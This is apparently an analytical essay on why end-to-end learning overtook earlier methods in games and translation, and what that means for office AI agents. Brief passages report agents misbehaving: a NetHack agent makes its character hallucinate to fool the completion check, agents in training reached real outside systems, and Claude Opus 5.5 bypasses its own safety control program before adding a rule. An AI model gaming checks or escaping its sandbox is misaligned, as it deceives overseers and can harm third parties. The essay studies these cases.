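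Some training data leaves out examples of agents recovering from mistakes. *Fara-1.5* used a judge model to rate each recorded attempt from 1 to 5 for efficiency, marking down loops and unnecessary clicks, and kept only attempts rated 4 or 5. The aim was to avoid a student model that was correct but slow, but the filter may also leave the student few examples of recovery. Fu and colleagues hid only the steps that led to error messages, so they probably kept more of the recoveries.

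Neither limit covers lasting errors, because both assume that a step adds at most 1 to the loss, so an attempt loses at most T, and that the next attempt begins as if nothing had happened. If a supplier leaves over a false accusation, the firm can lose more than the whole reconciliation was worth.

### What changed in 2024

For years researchers took the quadratic growth as a reason to distrust plain imitation on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this growth came from the training loss and the method of analysis. The older analysis counted only whether each action matched the expert's. Foster and colleagues analysed training with the logarithmic loss, −log q, which translation networks and language models also use, and worked out the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. Until the first departure,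 the learner is in situations the expert also reached, so the unfamiliar situations that follow add no extra factor of T.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their guarantee is

shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the most reward an attempt can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length T does not appear in this guarantee, but it did in the older one, which was R · T · ln(|Π|/δ) / n, apart from constants.

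Suppose a task is pass or fail, so R is 1, and the logarithm is 10. With 1,000 demonstrations, the new formula limits the learner's shortfall to 8 percentage points, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. The old formula gives a limit of about 100 points at 100 steps, which guarantees nothing. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, and the new limit grows only in proportion to T.

The example with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 still stands, because those two numbers fix how often the learner makes a mistake. The new result is about whether ε would stay at 0.01 on a longer task. If a learner departs from the expert in 8% of attempts on both a 100-step task and a 1,000-step task, it makes a mistake in about 0.08% of steps on the first and 0.008% on the second. This is possible because one network handles every step, so a longer demonstration gives it more examples to learn from. With a separate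 policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns when every step earns a reward.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari shooting game. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with episode length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. In a simplified test with generated text, length had little effect, though the results were less clear.

Two of their conditions look doubtful for office work. The first is that the expert's choices must not vary, but two bookkeepers will open the invoices in different orders, and a teacher model usually picks its actions partly at random. When choices vary and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² unless mistakes are recoverable. The second is that the network must be able to represent what the expert does, which it can't if a bookkeeper accepted a discrepancy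 because of an unrecorded phone call. Plain imitation of long tasks is less hopeless than people thought in 2010, but the old worry still applies where experts' choices vary and mistakes are hard to repair.

### Long sentences

Koehn and Knowles made an early measurement of how sentence length hurts an end-to-end translation system. They took the neural system that had beaten the pipelines on their largest data set and scored it on news sentences grouped by length. It did better than the phrase-based system on ordinary sentences but worse on those of 60 tokens or more. From 80 tokens, its quality dropped sharply because it stopped too early, producing translations about 86% of the proper length.

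A translation network of this kind bases each word partly on the words it has already written, but during training it saw the correct earlier words instead. Kääriäinen's example has the same setup, so accumulated errors are a plausible cause. The experiment can't separate them from other causes, such as the rarity of very long sentences in the training text.

The weakness did little to delay the takeover. News sentences averaged about 30 words, and the system started afresh with each one, so a mistake in one sentence never affected the next. The invoice agent does not start afresh. If it matches a payment to the wrong invoice on the first morning, another invoice will look unpaid, and the agent may write to the supplier about it that afternoon.

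### Whether agents have a half-life

For agents, the closest equivalent of a chart by sentence length is METR's data on time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation of how success falls with length. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then halves over every stretch of a fixed length, much as radioactive material decays:

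S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Under this model, an hour-long task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

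Given the 50% horizon, Ord's model also predicts the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times.

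Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fits a constant failure rate much worse. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, which at a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27. On 27-minute tasks, a constant rate would mean that 6% of attempts fail, while METR's fitted curve has 20% failing.

The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but 70% of tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other 30% a half-life of twenty minutes.

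| Length of task for a person | One half-life for all tasks (4 h 49 min) | 70% with ten hours, 30% with twenty minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 64% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 23% |

This invented mixture reproduces both of METR's figures. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths. At long lengths the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, and the curve flattens because it still succeeds only on the easier ones. Faulty tasks have the same effect, since a ten-minute task with a broken test looks like a very hard one. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the original paper that a mixture of difficulties would produce a curve like this.

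The other explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it goes on, perhaps because it has understood the task or because it catches its own mistakes. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the overall failure rate. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls during the task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant rate in February 2026.

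Opus 4.5's two horizons imply a k of about 0.48, between the values for other models and for people. But when Hamilton fitted all of the model's results, k was similar to that of other models. Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise. Hamilton also warned that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty.

### What repeated attempts add

If agents recover better as they go, a long task becomes less risky after a bad start, whereas if tasks merely differ in difficulty, each minute of a given task is as risky as the one before. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture of failure rates that rise during each task. Opus 4.5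 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If every task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. In the mixture above, two attempts at a task of 4 hours 49 minutes both succeed 36% of the time. That figure should be higher if the failure rate rises during a task and lower if it falls.

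Zhao's estimates point to a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the revised data, they do so for three of the five strong models that had enough runs from separate batches. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, they did so for none of ten models. The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics, which Zhao checked. I would therefore not rely on the rising rate, but the result weakens Hamilton's case for a falling one.

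*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on the same kinds of task at different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop did. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell fastest on a task called cipher, where one wrong early edit spoils every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards. In the terms of the 2010 theory, cipher has a very large u.

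*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues, from 23,392 attempts by ten models, that agents' success rates fall faster with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of long ones. The long tasks were about four times as long, so a constant failure rate predicts a pass rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. But the ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation predicts 34%. They averaged 52.1% on very long tasks. Averaging models with different failure rates flattens the curve, as mixing tasks does, but these averages are still poor evidence that the decline generally accelerates.

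METR's 2025 paper also compared transcripts from an older GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The newer model adapted much better to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information, and the invoice job involves both difficulties.

A 50% success rate is too low for an agent that pays bills, so the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon, but the data hardly constrain it. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes if the failure rate is constant, and about fifteen seconds if the 50% horizon is the same but k is 0.6.

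### Making mistakes reversible

Losing a game of Go changes nothing outside the board. Developers can't guarantee the same for an AI agent's mistakes in an office, but they have several partial substitutes for that guarantee.

| Substitute | In training | In use | What it can't reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh containers | Every failed attempt disappears | Little, since the firm's real accounts carry over | Anything outside the container |
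| Snapshots and undo | Developers can restart from the middle of an attempt | Repairs files, drafts and entries | Letters, payments, deletions on other people's systems |
| Synthetic sites | Agents can practise purchases and messages | None directly | Nothing real happens |
| Human approval | Too slow for thousands of attempts, so models play the user | Stops a bad step before it happens | A bad step that the person approves |

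Containers and synthetic sites mainly help with training. Containers suit coding because the whole task fits inside one, but purchases and messages don't fit. Fara-1.5's developers handled those in two ways.

On live websites, the agent that produced the training examples was barred from irreversible actions such as creating accounts or posting on forums. When the agent asked its simulated user a question, another model checked the question against a list of forbidden effects, including logins, payments and real messages. If the answer could lead to one of them, the system stopped the attempt and discarded it. Examples from live sites therefore end before the irreversible step, which matters most.

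For that step, the developers built six synthetic sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding model wrote each site from recordings of people using a similar one, and people reviewed it over three to five rounds. The email site contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with consistent projects and colleagues. After every attempt, the system compares the database with its starting state and then resets it. A judge model checks that the agent made the intended change and no other, so an agent that sends the right email but accidentally sends a second one fails.

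Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks on these sites, compared with 18.8% for a predecessor trained only on the open web and 79.4% for the agent that had produced the examples. In the experiment with four public websites, practice on copies raised success on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. But in tests on live sites, the agent had instructions to stop before any irreversible action. The experiment therefore shows that browsing skills transfer, but not whether care with payments does.

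Resetting also has a drawback, because it erases the consequences of an agent's actions. Sending a false accusation is then no worse for the agent than drafting one, so it has no reason to treat the two differently unless the grader penalises the sending. Fara-1.5 adds such a penalty with a check on what it calls critical points. The check depends on whether the user has authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task, and supplied any personal information that a form requires. Each of the eight combinations has a correct behaviour. Someone who asks for a standard room from 20 to 25 December hasn't given permission to book it, so the agent should fill in the form, ask for anything missing and wait. If the request ends "Submit when complete", the agent may go ahead. The training data excludes any example that crossed a critical point without approval. The previous model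 had learned always to stop at critical points, while the new one continues once the user agrees, and Fara-1.5 reports that it stops about as often as before when it should.

The office manager's request to "write to the suppliers" would be a difficult case for this check because it could be permission to send the letters or only to draft them.

### When training reached real systems

All the substitutes for training rely on the agent's actions staying inside the copy. That assumption failed in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test or in training had affected real systems belonging to other organisations, which resetting the environment cannot undo. Both companies paused some of their training as a result.

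In the comparison with earlier fields, the pauses in training matter as much as the damage. Nobody had to stop training a speech recogniser because of what it had done to another organisation's computers. Those systems could practise freely partly because they could not act on anything. An agent has to act to learn its job, so how freely it can practise depends on how well its developers isolate it, and isolation gets harder as agents become more capable. Better isolation could restore most of the earlier systems' advantage, but it would make each environment more expensive and keep agents away from the live sites that currently supply much of their training.

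### Undo and approval in use

Once an agent is working for a firm, fresh copies don't help, and the firm has to rely on undo and approval. Undo works well for whatever the firm controls. Programmers keep every earlier version of their files, and an accounting program can reverse an entry by adding an opposite one. These tools lower u, because a mistake that would have spoiled the rest of the task now takes a few steps to repair. The agent still has to notice the mistake, and in the invoice job many mistakes produce no error message.

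Restoring an earlier state can also make a lasting error worse. Suppose an agent sends a supplier a letter, then finds a mistake in the accounts and restores yesterday's snapshot. The supplier still has the letter, but it is no longer in the firm's records, so the agent may send a second, contradictory letter when it tries again. Software that restores snapshots therefore needs a separate record of everything that has left the firm.

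Approval is the only one of the four substitutes that acts before a lasting error happens. Suppose the invoice job involves 60 letters, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that at least one bad letter goes out is 45%. If the manager reads every letter and catches four fifths of the mistakes, the chance falls to 11%. At two minutes a letter, this takes her two hours, while a bookkeeper would need two days to do the whole job.

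The calculation assumes that she keeps catching four fifths. A manager who has approved fifty good letters in a row will probably read the fifty-first less carefully, and those runs get longer as the agent improves.

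## Games and translation tasks where some conditions were missing

Some harder games, and translation between languages that share no translated texts, come closer than the four earlier takeovers to testing which of the five conditions matter, because each lacked something different. Researchers found different ways to compensate. But there are only a handful of cases, and the successes are better known than the failures. Methods and computing budgets also changed from one case to the next, so a condition that seemed essential in 2015 may have been essential only to the methods used then.

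The dungeon game NetHack is the hardest case to explain with the five conditions. It seemed to meet nearly all of them, but hand-written programs still beat neural networks.

### The 2021 NetHack challenge

To win NetHack, a text-based game first released in 1987, a player has to descend about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The program builds a new dungeon for every game and shows only the parts the player has explored. Vladislav Kurenkov of the Russian research institute AIRI explains in Kommersant's *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* that objects change too, so a blue potion may heal the character in one game and poison it in the next. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of key presses, and death is permanent.

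In 2020, Facebook's AI laboratory released the NetHack Learning Environment, which runs the real game, so the simulation is exact. The screen format and the available keys stay the same, the game keeps score, and losing harms nobody. Practice also took little computing power. One starter system played 480 games at once on a single consumer graphics card and averaged about 700 points after less than a day of training.

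*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest open to any method, hand-written or learned. It drew 631 submissions in 144 days. The organisers ranked the finalists by number of wins and then by median score, over thousands of games with varying starting characters. Nobody won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

The winner, AutoAscend, was hand-written. One part tracked the layout of every level visited, the contents of the character's bag, and the monsters, including which ones were peaceful. The other part chose among strategies such as exploring, fighting and healing, and a more urgent strategy could interrupt a less urgent one. In a fight, AutoAscend scored 34 possible actions and took the best. It ate safe, fresh corpses until it was full and used its rations only when hungry. If it was about to faint from hunger,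 it prayed, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. The best neural entry, from a team called RAPH, also used hand-written rules to decide when to explore, eat or fight. A trained network handled only the fighting, using features that other hand-written code extracted from the map.

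Even so, 5,300 is only a little above a beginner's score, and human games that end in victory average 6.98 million. The score is also only a rough measure of progress. Some entries kept weak characters on the top level, where the monsters are less dangerous. This protected their scores but probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

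Automatic checks can fail in stranger ways. In a NetHack experiment described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent found a way to make its own character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look in the game. When a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, the environment marked the task as complete.

Hambro and colleagues gave several reasons for the gap. Programmers could write a strategy such as "find Minetown" directly, but a network that presses one key at a time rarely discovers such a plan. Nobody knew a good way to give a network the facts in the NetHack Wiki, such as the abilities of each monster. Networks also struggled to connect a result with a decision made long before. For example, Kurenkov says starvation is the second most common cause of death among his group's bots, because they neglected food several thousand turns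 earlier.

### Networks trained on the winning bot's games

In 2021 NetHack had little data that paired screens with the keys players pressed. Online servers had stored many human games, but the recordings don't include the keys. The AutoAscend bot could fill that gap, since its developers can log every key it presses. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, ran it for 109,907 games and recorded 3.2 billion transitions, each with the screen, the key pressed and the strategy the bot was following. They then trained networks to imitate the bot.

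| System | Training | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, a network with a running memory of the game | Imitation | 658 | 403 |
| LSTM that also predicts the bot's strategy | Imitation | 931 | 614 |
| LSTM combined with a transformer | Imitation | 1,318 | 914 |
| LSTM that also predicts the bot's strategy | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | Hand-written | 8,556 | 4,918 |

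The best network scored less than a fifth of the bot's mean. Predicting the strategy before the key helped the plain LSTM, which supports the organisers' view that networks lacked strategy, but it made the transformer version worse when that network learned by imitation alone. The mean score levelled off at about 1,000 as the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, and a network with twice as many parameters did worse. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that "scale alone is not enough".

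Their experiment is weaker evidence against scale than it sounds. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor, and would have had to process nearly 19,000 transitions per second to get through all 3.2 billion once. The LSTMs fitted even their training games badly, which usually means a network is too small or hasn't trained for long enough. Later in 2023, Tuyls and colleagues increased network size, data and computation together and found that scores kept rising. Their agents scored about 50% higher than earlier imitators but still well below the bot.

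The recordings may also have held the networks back. They contain only the text screen that a human player sees, while the environment gives programs more detailed data and AutoAscend also keeps its own notes. The bot can therefore press different keys on two similar screens, for reasons the network would have to work out from thousands of earlier screens. Foster and colleagues' more favorable guarantee for imitation doesn't cover an expert whose choices the learner can't reproduce.

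The teacher, AutoAscend, never got halfway through the game in about 109,000 attempts, according to Kurenkov, so the 3.2 billion transitions contain no example of how to play the second half. The dataset also has far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. At AutoAscend's average of about 29,500 transitions per game, matching that number would take 145 billion transitions.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher, did better with scale. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports scores that were still improving after 30 billion training samples. Scores were much lower for the Ranger and Archaeologist characters than for the Monk, who starts as a skilled unarmed fighter and can do well early on without learning to equip weapons.

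### Language models in the dungeon

Language models are a test of the organisers' point about prior knowledge, because their pretraining data probably included a lot about NetHack. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play the game with three sets of actions. One set had only single key presses, another had 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, and the third had both. The progress score estimates a human player's chance of winning after reaching the same depth and experience level as the agent.

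| Average over 14 models | Key presses only | Both | Skills only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress score | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level of NetHack in 3% of its games when it chose individual key presses and in 84% when it chose skills. It can probably explain how to survive the game, but it still died near the entrance when it had to turn that knowledge into thousands of separate key presses.

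The skills also sped up training. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning for the same number of updates, and the models with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those with key presses. One skill covers many key presses, so the agent makes fewer decisions before it sees a result, and random exploration is more likely to make progress. The comparison is unusually clean because only the set of actions differed. The training was too short to show whether the advantage of the hand-written skills would last.

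Key presses can let a model do things its skills don't cover. In one NetHack game, a guard found GPT-5 in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold, which no skill allowed. After several failed attempts, the model pressed the keys to drop the gold, walked out and returned to the exploring skill. Cupiał and colleagues write that their results "do not come close to solving NetHack".

Newer models with better memory have got further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a log of everything they had seen and done, which they could search with code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 played series of five games, each series in a single dungeon. The best game in each series averaged 24.5% on the progress scale with the log and 13.5% without it. The first game of one series reached 25.7%, above the previous public best of 20.6% by GPT-6 Astra, and one series reached 40.8%.

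These results are mostly the best of several attempts, and the log barely helped in the first game of a series. Repeating the same dungeon also makes the task easier, since the agent can remember where the stairs and dangers are. Death still ends each game, but the agent now starts the next one with knowledge from earlier games.

Some agents now write their own scaffolds. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 used a control program that blocked risky prayers, much as AutoAscend's rule did. In an early game, the agent bypassed the program, prayed directly and died with 576 points. It then added a rule to pray only through the program. In a later game it followed the rule, recovered fully and went on to score 25,822. These two games were selected examples, and later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died.

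It isn't clear whether any learned agent now plays better than AutoAscend on average. Kurenkov says a reinforcement-learning agent overtook it in September 2026, scoring 17% on the progress scale to AutoAscend's 8%, but he doesn't name the agent. He warns that the figures come from different dungeons and different numbers of games. He reports 13% for language models that play directly. His claim that no system has passed 20% conflicts with Fox and colleagues' results, unless he meant averages.

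### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II hides most of the battlefield, so a player has to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. A game involves thousands of actions, each chosen from an enormous number of options. StarCraft II had a simulator and a clear result, but training a network from random moves by having it play against itself, which had worked for Go, worked badly. A random player almost never finds a sensible opening. Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a network that learns to beat its latest version may forget how to beat an older one.

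DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) compensated with human data. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by good players, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league that included frozen copies of earlier versions and "exploiters", networks that trained to find the others' weaknesses. The league often picked opponents for a player with a probability proportional to

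(1 − x)^p

where x is the player's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the league favours hard opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the player beats 30% of the time comes up 49 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The final system ranked above 99.8% of human players. When DeepMind left out the human games, the result was far weaker.

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes, and each team can't see much of the map. A match lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, makes roughly 20,000 decisions. OpenAI trained it without human games, rewarding it for winning and for things that usually help a team win, such as earning gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings.

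Some arithmetic shows why a reward for winning teaches little at first. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by γ for every step it lies in the future, where γ is slightly below 1. In 2018 OpenAI reported a γ of 0.9997. The value of a win at the first decision is then

0.9997^20,000 ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of a percent of its full value. In a 100,000-step game of NetHack, the same γ would leave less than a trillionth. The rewards for gold and buildings arrive much sooner after the decisions that earned them.

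OpenAI Five also trained on about 45,000 years of play over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won more than 99% of about 7,000 games against the public. Hand-written rules bought the items, so the system wasn't purely end to end, and OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. In a simpler version with one player on each side, OpenAI found that the system could also learn from a reward for winning alone, without the extra rewards, but it learned much more slowly and ended up weaker.

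### Rare rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and Slay the Spire

Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, had an exact simulator, a fixed interface and an automatic score, but the score rarely changed. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to a key. A system that presses buttons at random almost never does this. In 2015 DeepMind's general Atari player scored zero on it, though it beat people at many other games. In 2018 OpenAI beat the average human score by rewarding its agent for reaching unfamiliar screens.

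The biggest jump came from Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in late 2018. They thought that earlier agents forgot promising places and rarely got back to them. Go-Explore works in two phases, and the first repeats a simple loop:

1. It shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place.
2. It keeps an archive of places, with a saved copy of the game for each.
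3. It picks a place from the archive, usually a less explored one, and restores the saved copy.
4. It plays random moves from there and adds any new places, or better routes to old ones, to the archive.

Go-Explore's first phase trains no network, and its best routes work only if the game repeats itself exactly. In the second phase, a network learns to play the routes reliably while the game randomly ignores some of its commands. It first practises from near the end of a route, then from earlier and earlier points. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge, several times the previous best. The method relied heavily on restoring saved games, although a later version trained a network to return to each place by playing.

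Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player climbs a tower, also has rare rewards. As in NetHack, death ends the attempt and the next tower is different. GIGAZINE's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達* reports on a system that a hobbyist ran on a home computer. When only winning earned a reward, the system lost so often that it came to rate every move as losing and stopped learning. The developer then added rewards for climbing higher and keeping more health. The system first won after about 460,000 games, and the developer claims it reached a 90% win rate at the highest difficulty after 13.8 million.

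AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* describes a research system that clears a notoriously hard level of the sequel about 80% of the time. It also received rewards in stages, for each floor it climbed and each boss it defeated.

### Translation without parallel text

In supervised translation, neural systems needed millions of words of paired data to overtake pipelines. In 2017 and 2018, two research groups trained translation systems without any paired data. They relied on languages describing much the same world, so that words have similar relations to each other in different languages. "Dog" is close to "cat" and far from "Tuesday" in English, and the same is true of the French words. A program can turn each vocabulary into a cloud of points and rotate one cloud until it roughly matches the other. Neighbouring points from the two clouds then give a rough dictionary.

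The network starts from this dictionary and trains on ordinary sentences from both languages. For each sentence x, it reduces

−log P(x | C(x)) − log P(x | T(x))

C(x) is x with some words missing or out of order, and the first term teaches the network what good sentences look like. T(x) is the network's own rough translation of x into the other language, and the second term trains it to recover x, much like the back-translation that supervised systems use to get extra sentence pairs. As the translations improve, they become better training material. This serves the same purpose as AlphaGo Zero's self-play, but translation has no rules that determine whether T(x) means the same as x.

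The first such neural system scored about 15 BLEU from English to French. Later in 2018, Facebook's researchers applied the idea to both phrase-based and neural systems, which scored about 28 and 25 respectively. Phrase-based systems had also done better in supervised translation when sentence pairs were scarce. In 2019, pretraining one network on text in both languages raised the score to about 33, which was higher than the phrase-based system's but still well below the roughly 41 that supervised systems reached.

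Unsupervised translation depended on similar languages and similar texts. It produced almost nothing usable between English and Nepali or Sinhala, with BLEU scores below 1 out of 100. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) found that training on 50,000 translated sentences gave better results than the best unsupervised method in every task tested. The lack of translated sentences therefore delayed neural translation by a few years for related languages and much longer for distant ones.

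Language models later learned to translate without any training aimed at it. In 2020, GPT-3 achieved a BLEU score of about 39 from French to English after seeing 64 examples in its prompt. By 2024, a general-purpose language model led the field's main annual contest in most language pairs. But their training text still included translations. Google researchers found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in the pretraining text of PaLM, one of Google's models. People had put these translations on the web for other reasons. When the researchers removed them from the training text, smaller models translated much worse, but the effect shrank as models grew.

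### Comparing the cases

| Case | Paired data | Fixed interface | Cheap simulator | Automatic score | Errors that cost little | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetHack | Almost none in 2021, then 3.2 billion transitions from a bot | Yes, map partly hidden | Exact | Game score, a loose measure of progress | Harmless, but death ends the game | Hand-written bot won in 2021; learned agents reportedly ahead in 2026 |
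| StarCraft II | 971,000 human games | Yes, map partly hidden | Exact | Win or loss | Harmless | Above 99.8% of ranked players in 2019 |
| Dota 2 | None | Yes, map partly hidden | Exact | Win or loss, plus hand-chosen rewards | Harmless | Beat the world champions in 2019, with some hand-written rules |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None for Go-Explore | Yes | Exact, with saved states | Points, but very rarely | Harmless | Zero in 2015, above the average human in 2018 |
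| Slay the Spire and its sequel | None | Yes | Yes | Winning, plus rewards for progress | Harmless, but death ends the attempt | Reported win rates of 80–90% |
| Translation without parallel text | None, then pairs found in web text | Yes | None | BLEU on a small translated test set | Harmless | Neural ahead of phrase-based in 2019, for related languages |

Systems for Dota 2, Montezuma's Revenge and Slay the Spire succeeded without paired data from people because the simulator supplied attempts and results. Translation had no simulator, but systems could learn from unpaired text in each language. Hidden information didn't prevent success in StarCraft II or Dota 2 either. The clearest delay came from a score that rarely changed, which set back progress on Montezuma's Revenge by about three years and stalled the Slay the Spire system until the developer added intermediate rewards. Someone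 who understands a game can often choose such rewards easily, such as a reward for each tower floor reached, but they are harder to choose for a task like writing a letter to a supplier.

Every case in the table had a fixed interface, an automatic way to compare systems, and errors that harmed nobody, so the comparison can't show whether end-to-end learning could take over without them. These are also the three conditions that the invoice job meets least well. Looking at more games wouldn't help much, because researchers choose games largely for these features.

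NetHack shows that the conditions were not sufficient, at least for the methods and budgets of 2021 to 2023. Possible explanations are the length of the game, permanent death, the need for strategy, the amount of background knowledge required and the limited computation. Slay the Spire suggests that permanent death in a new setting each time isn't enough to prevent learning, but its games are much shorter. GPT-5's early deaths suggest that background knowledge wasn't the main thing missing, though the hand-written skills helped it a lot.

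Minecraft offers a rough comparison with NetHack, another long game, but one in which death is permanent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, four agents running Gemini 4 Argon killed Minecraft's final boss after 605 deaths. After a fireball destroyed some of their items, they worked out the cause and wrote rules to prevent it from happening again. But they played on the easy setting, and a software library gave them the positions of blocks and creatures, so the difference in results between the two games may have other causes.

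The effect of computation is especially hard to separate from that of the other conditions. OpenAI Five made about 7.5 decisions per second of play, so its 45,000 years of play come to roughly 10 trillion decisions, more than 300 times the 30 billion samples in the large NetHack experiment of 2025. A NetHack agent given as much training as OpenAI Five might still die early in the game, but without such a run, nobody can tell how much of the gap in performance was due to the game and how much to the smaller amount of training.

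## Where agents have improved most, and whether the conditions explain it

Three of the five conditions are a simulator that is easy to run, errors that do little harm and an automatic score. If these mattered to end-to-end learning's success in earlier fields, agents should improve fastest at work that a developer can copy, reset after each attempt and score with a program. Coding and mathematics fit best. Operating a computer through its screen should come next, because somebody has to build copies of the software. Freelance projects are harder to score, and open-ended research is probably the hardest.

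| Kind of work | Can a developer copy the setting? | Can a developer reset it? | What scores an attempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding and mathematics | Yes, a container or just the text of the problem | Yes, almost free | Hidden tests or a known answer |
| Computer use | Yes, but someone has to build the websites | Yes | Mostly programs that check the final state |
| Freelance and office projects | The files, but not the client | The files | People, or a rubric |
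| Open-ended research | Code and data, but not the field's opinion | Mostly | Other researchers |

Comparing scores across benchmarks is a poor way to test the prediction, because benchmark builders pick tasks that current models fail. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard page for a computer-use benchmark, also lists the best results on 18 other benchmarks in autumn 2026. The best coding results range from 16.6% to 65.8% and the best office results from 15.8% to 46.9%, so almost all of the office range falls within the coding range. It is more informative to look at how quickly scores rise on a single benchmark.

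### Coding and mathematics

The steepest rise came in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, down from the original 50. Errors in the original set may have lowered scores, but they can't explain most of a rise that large.

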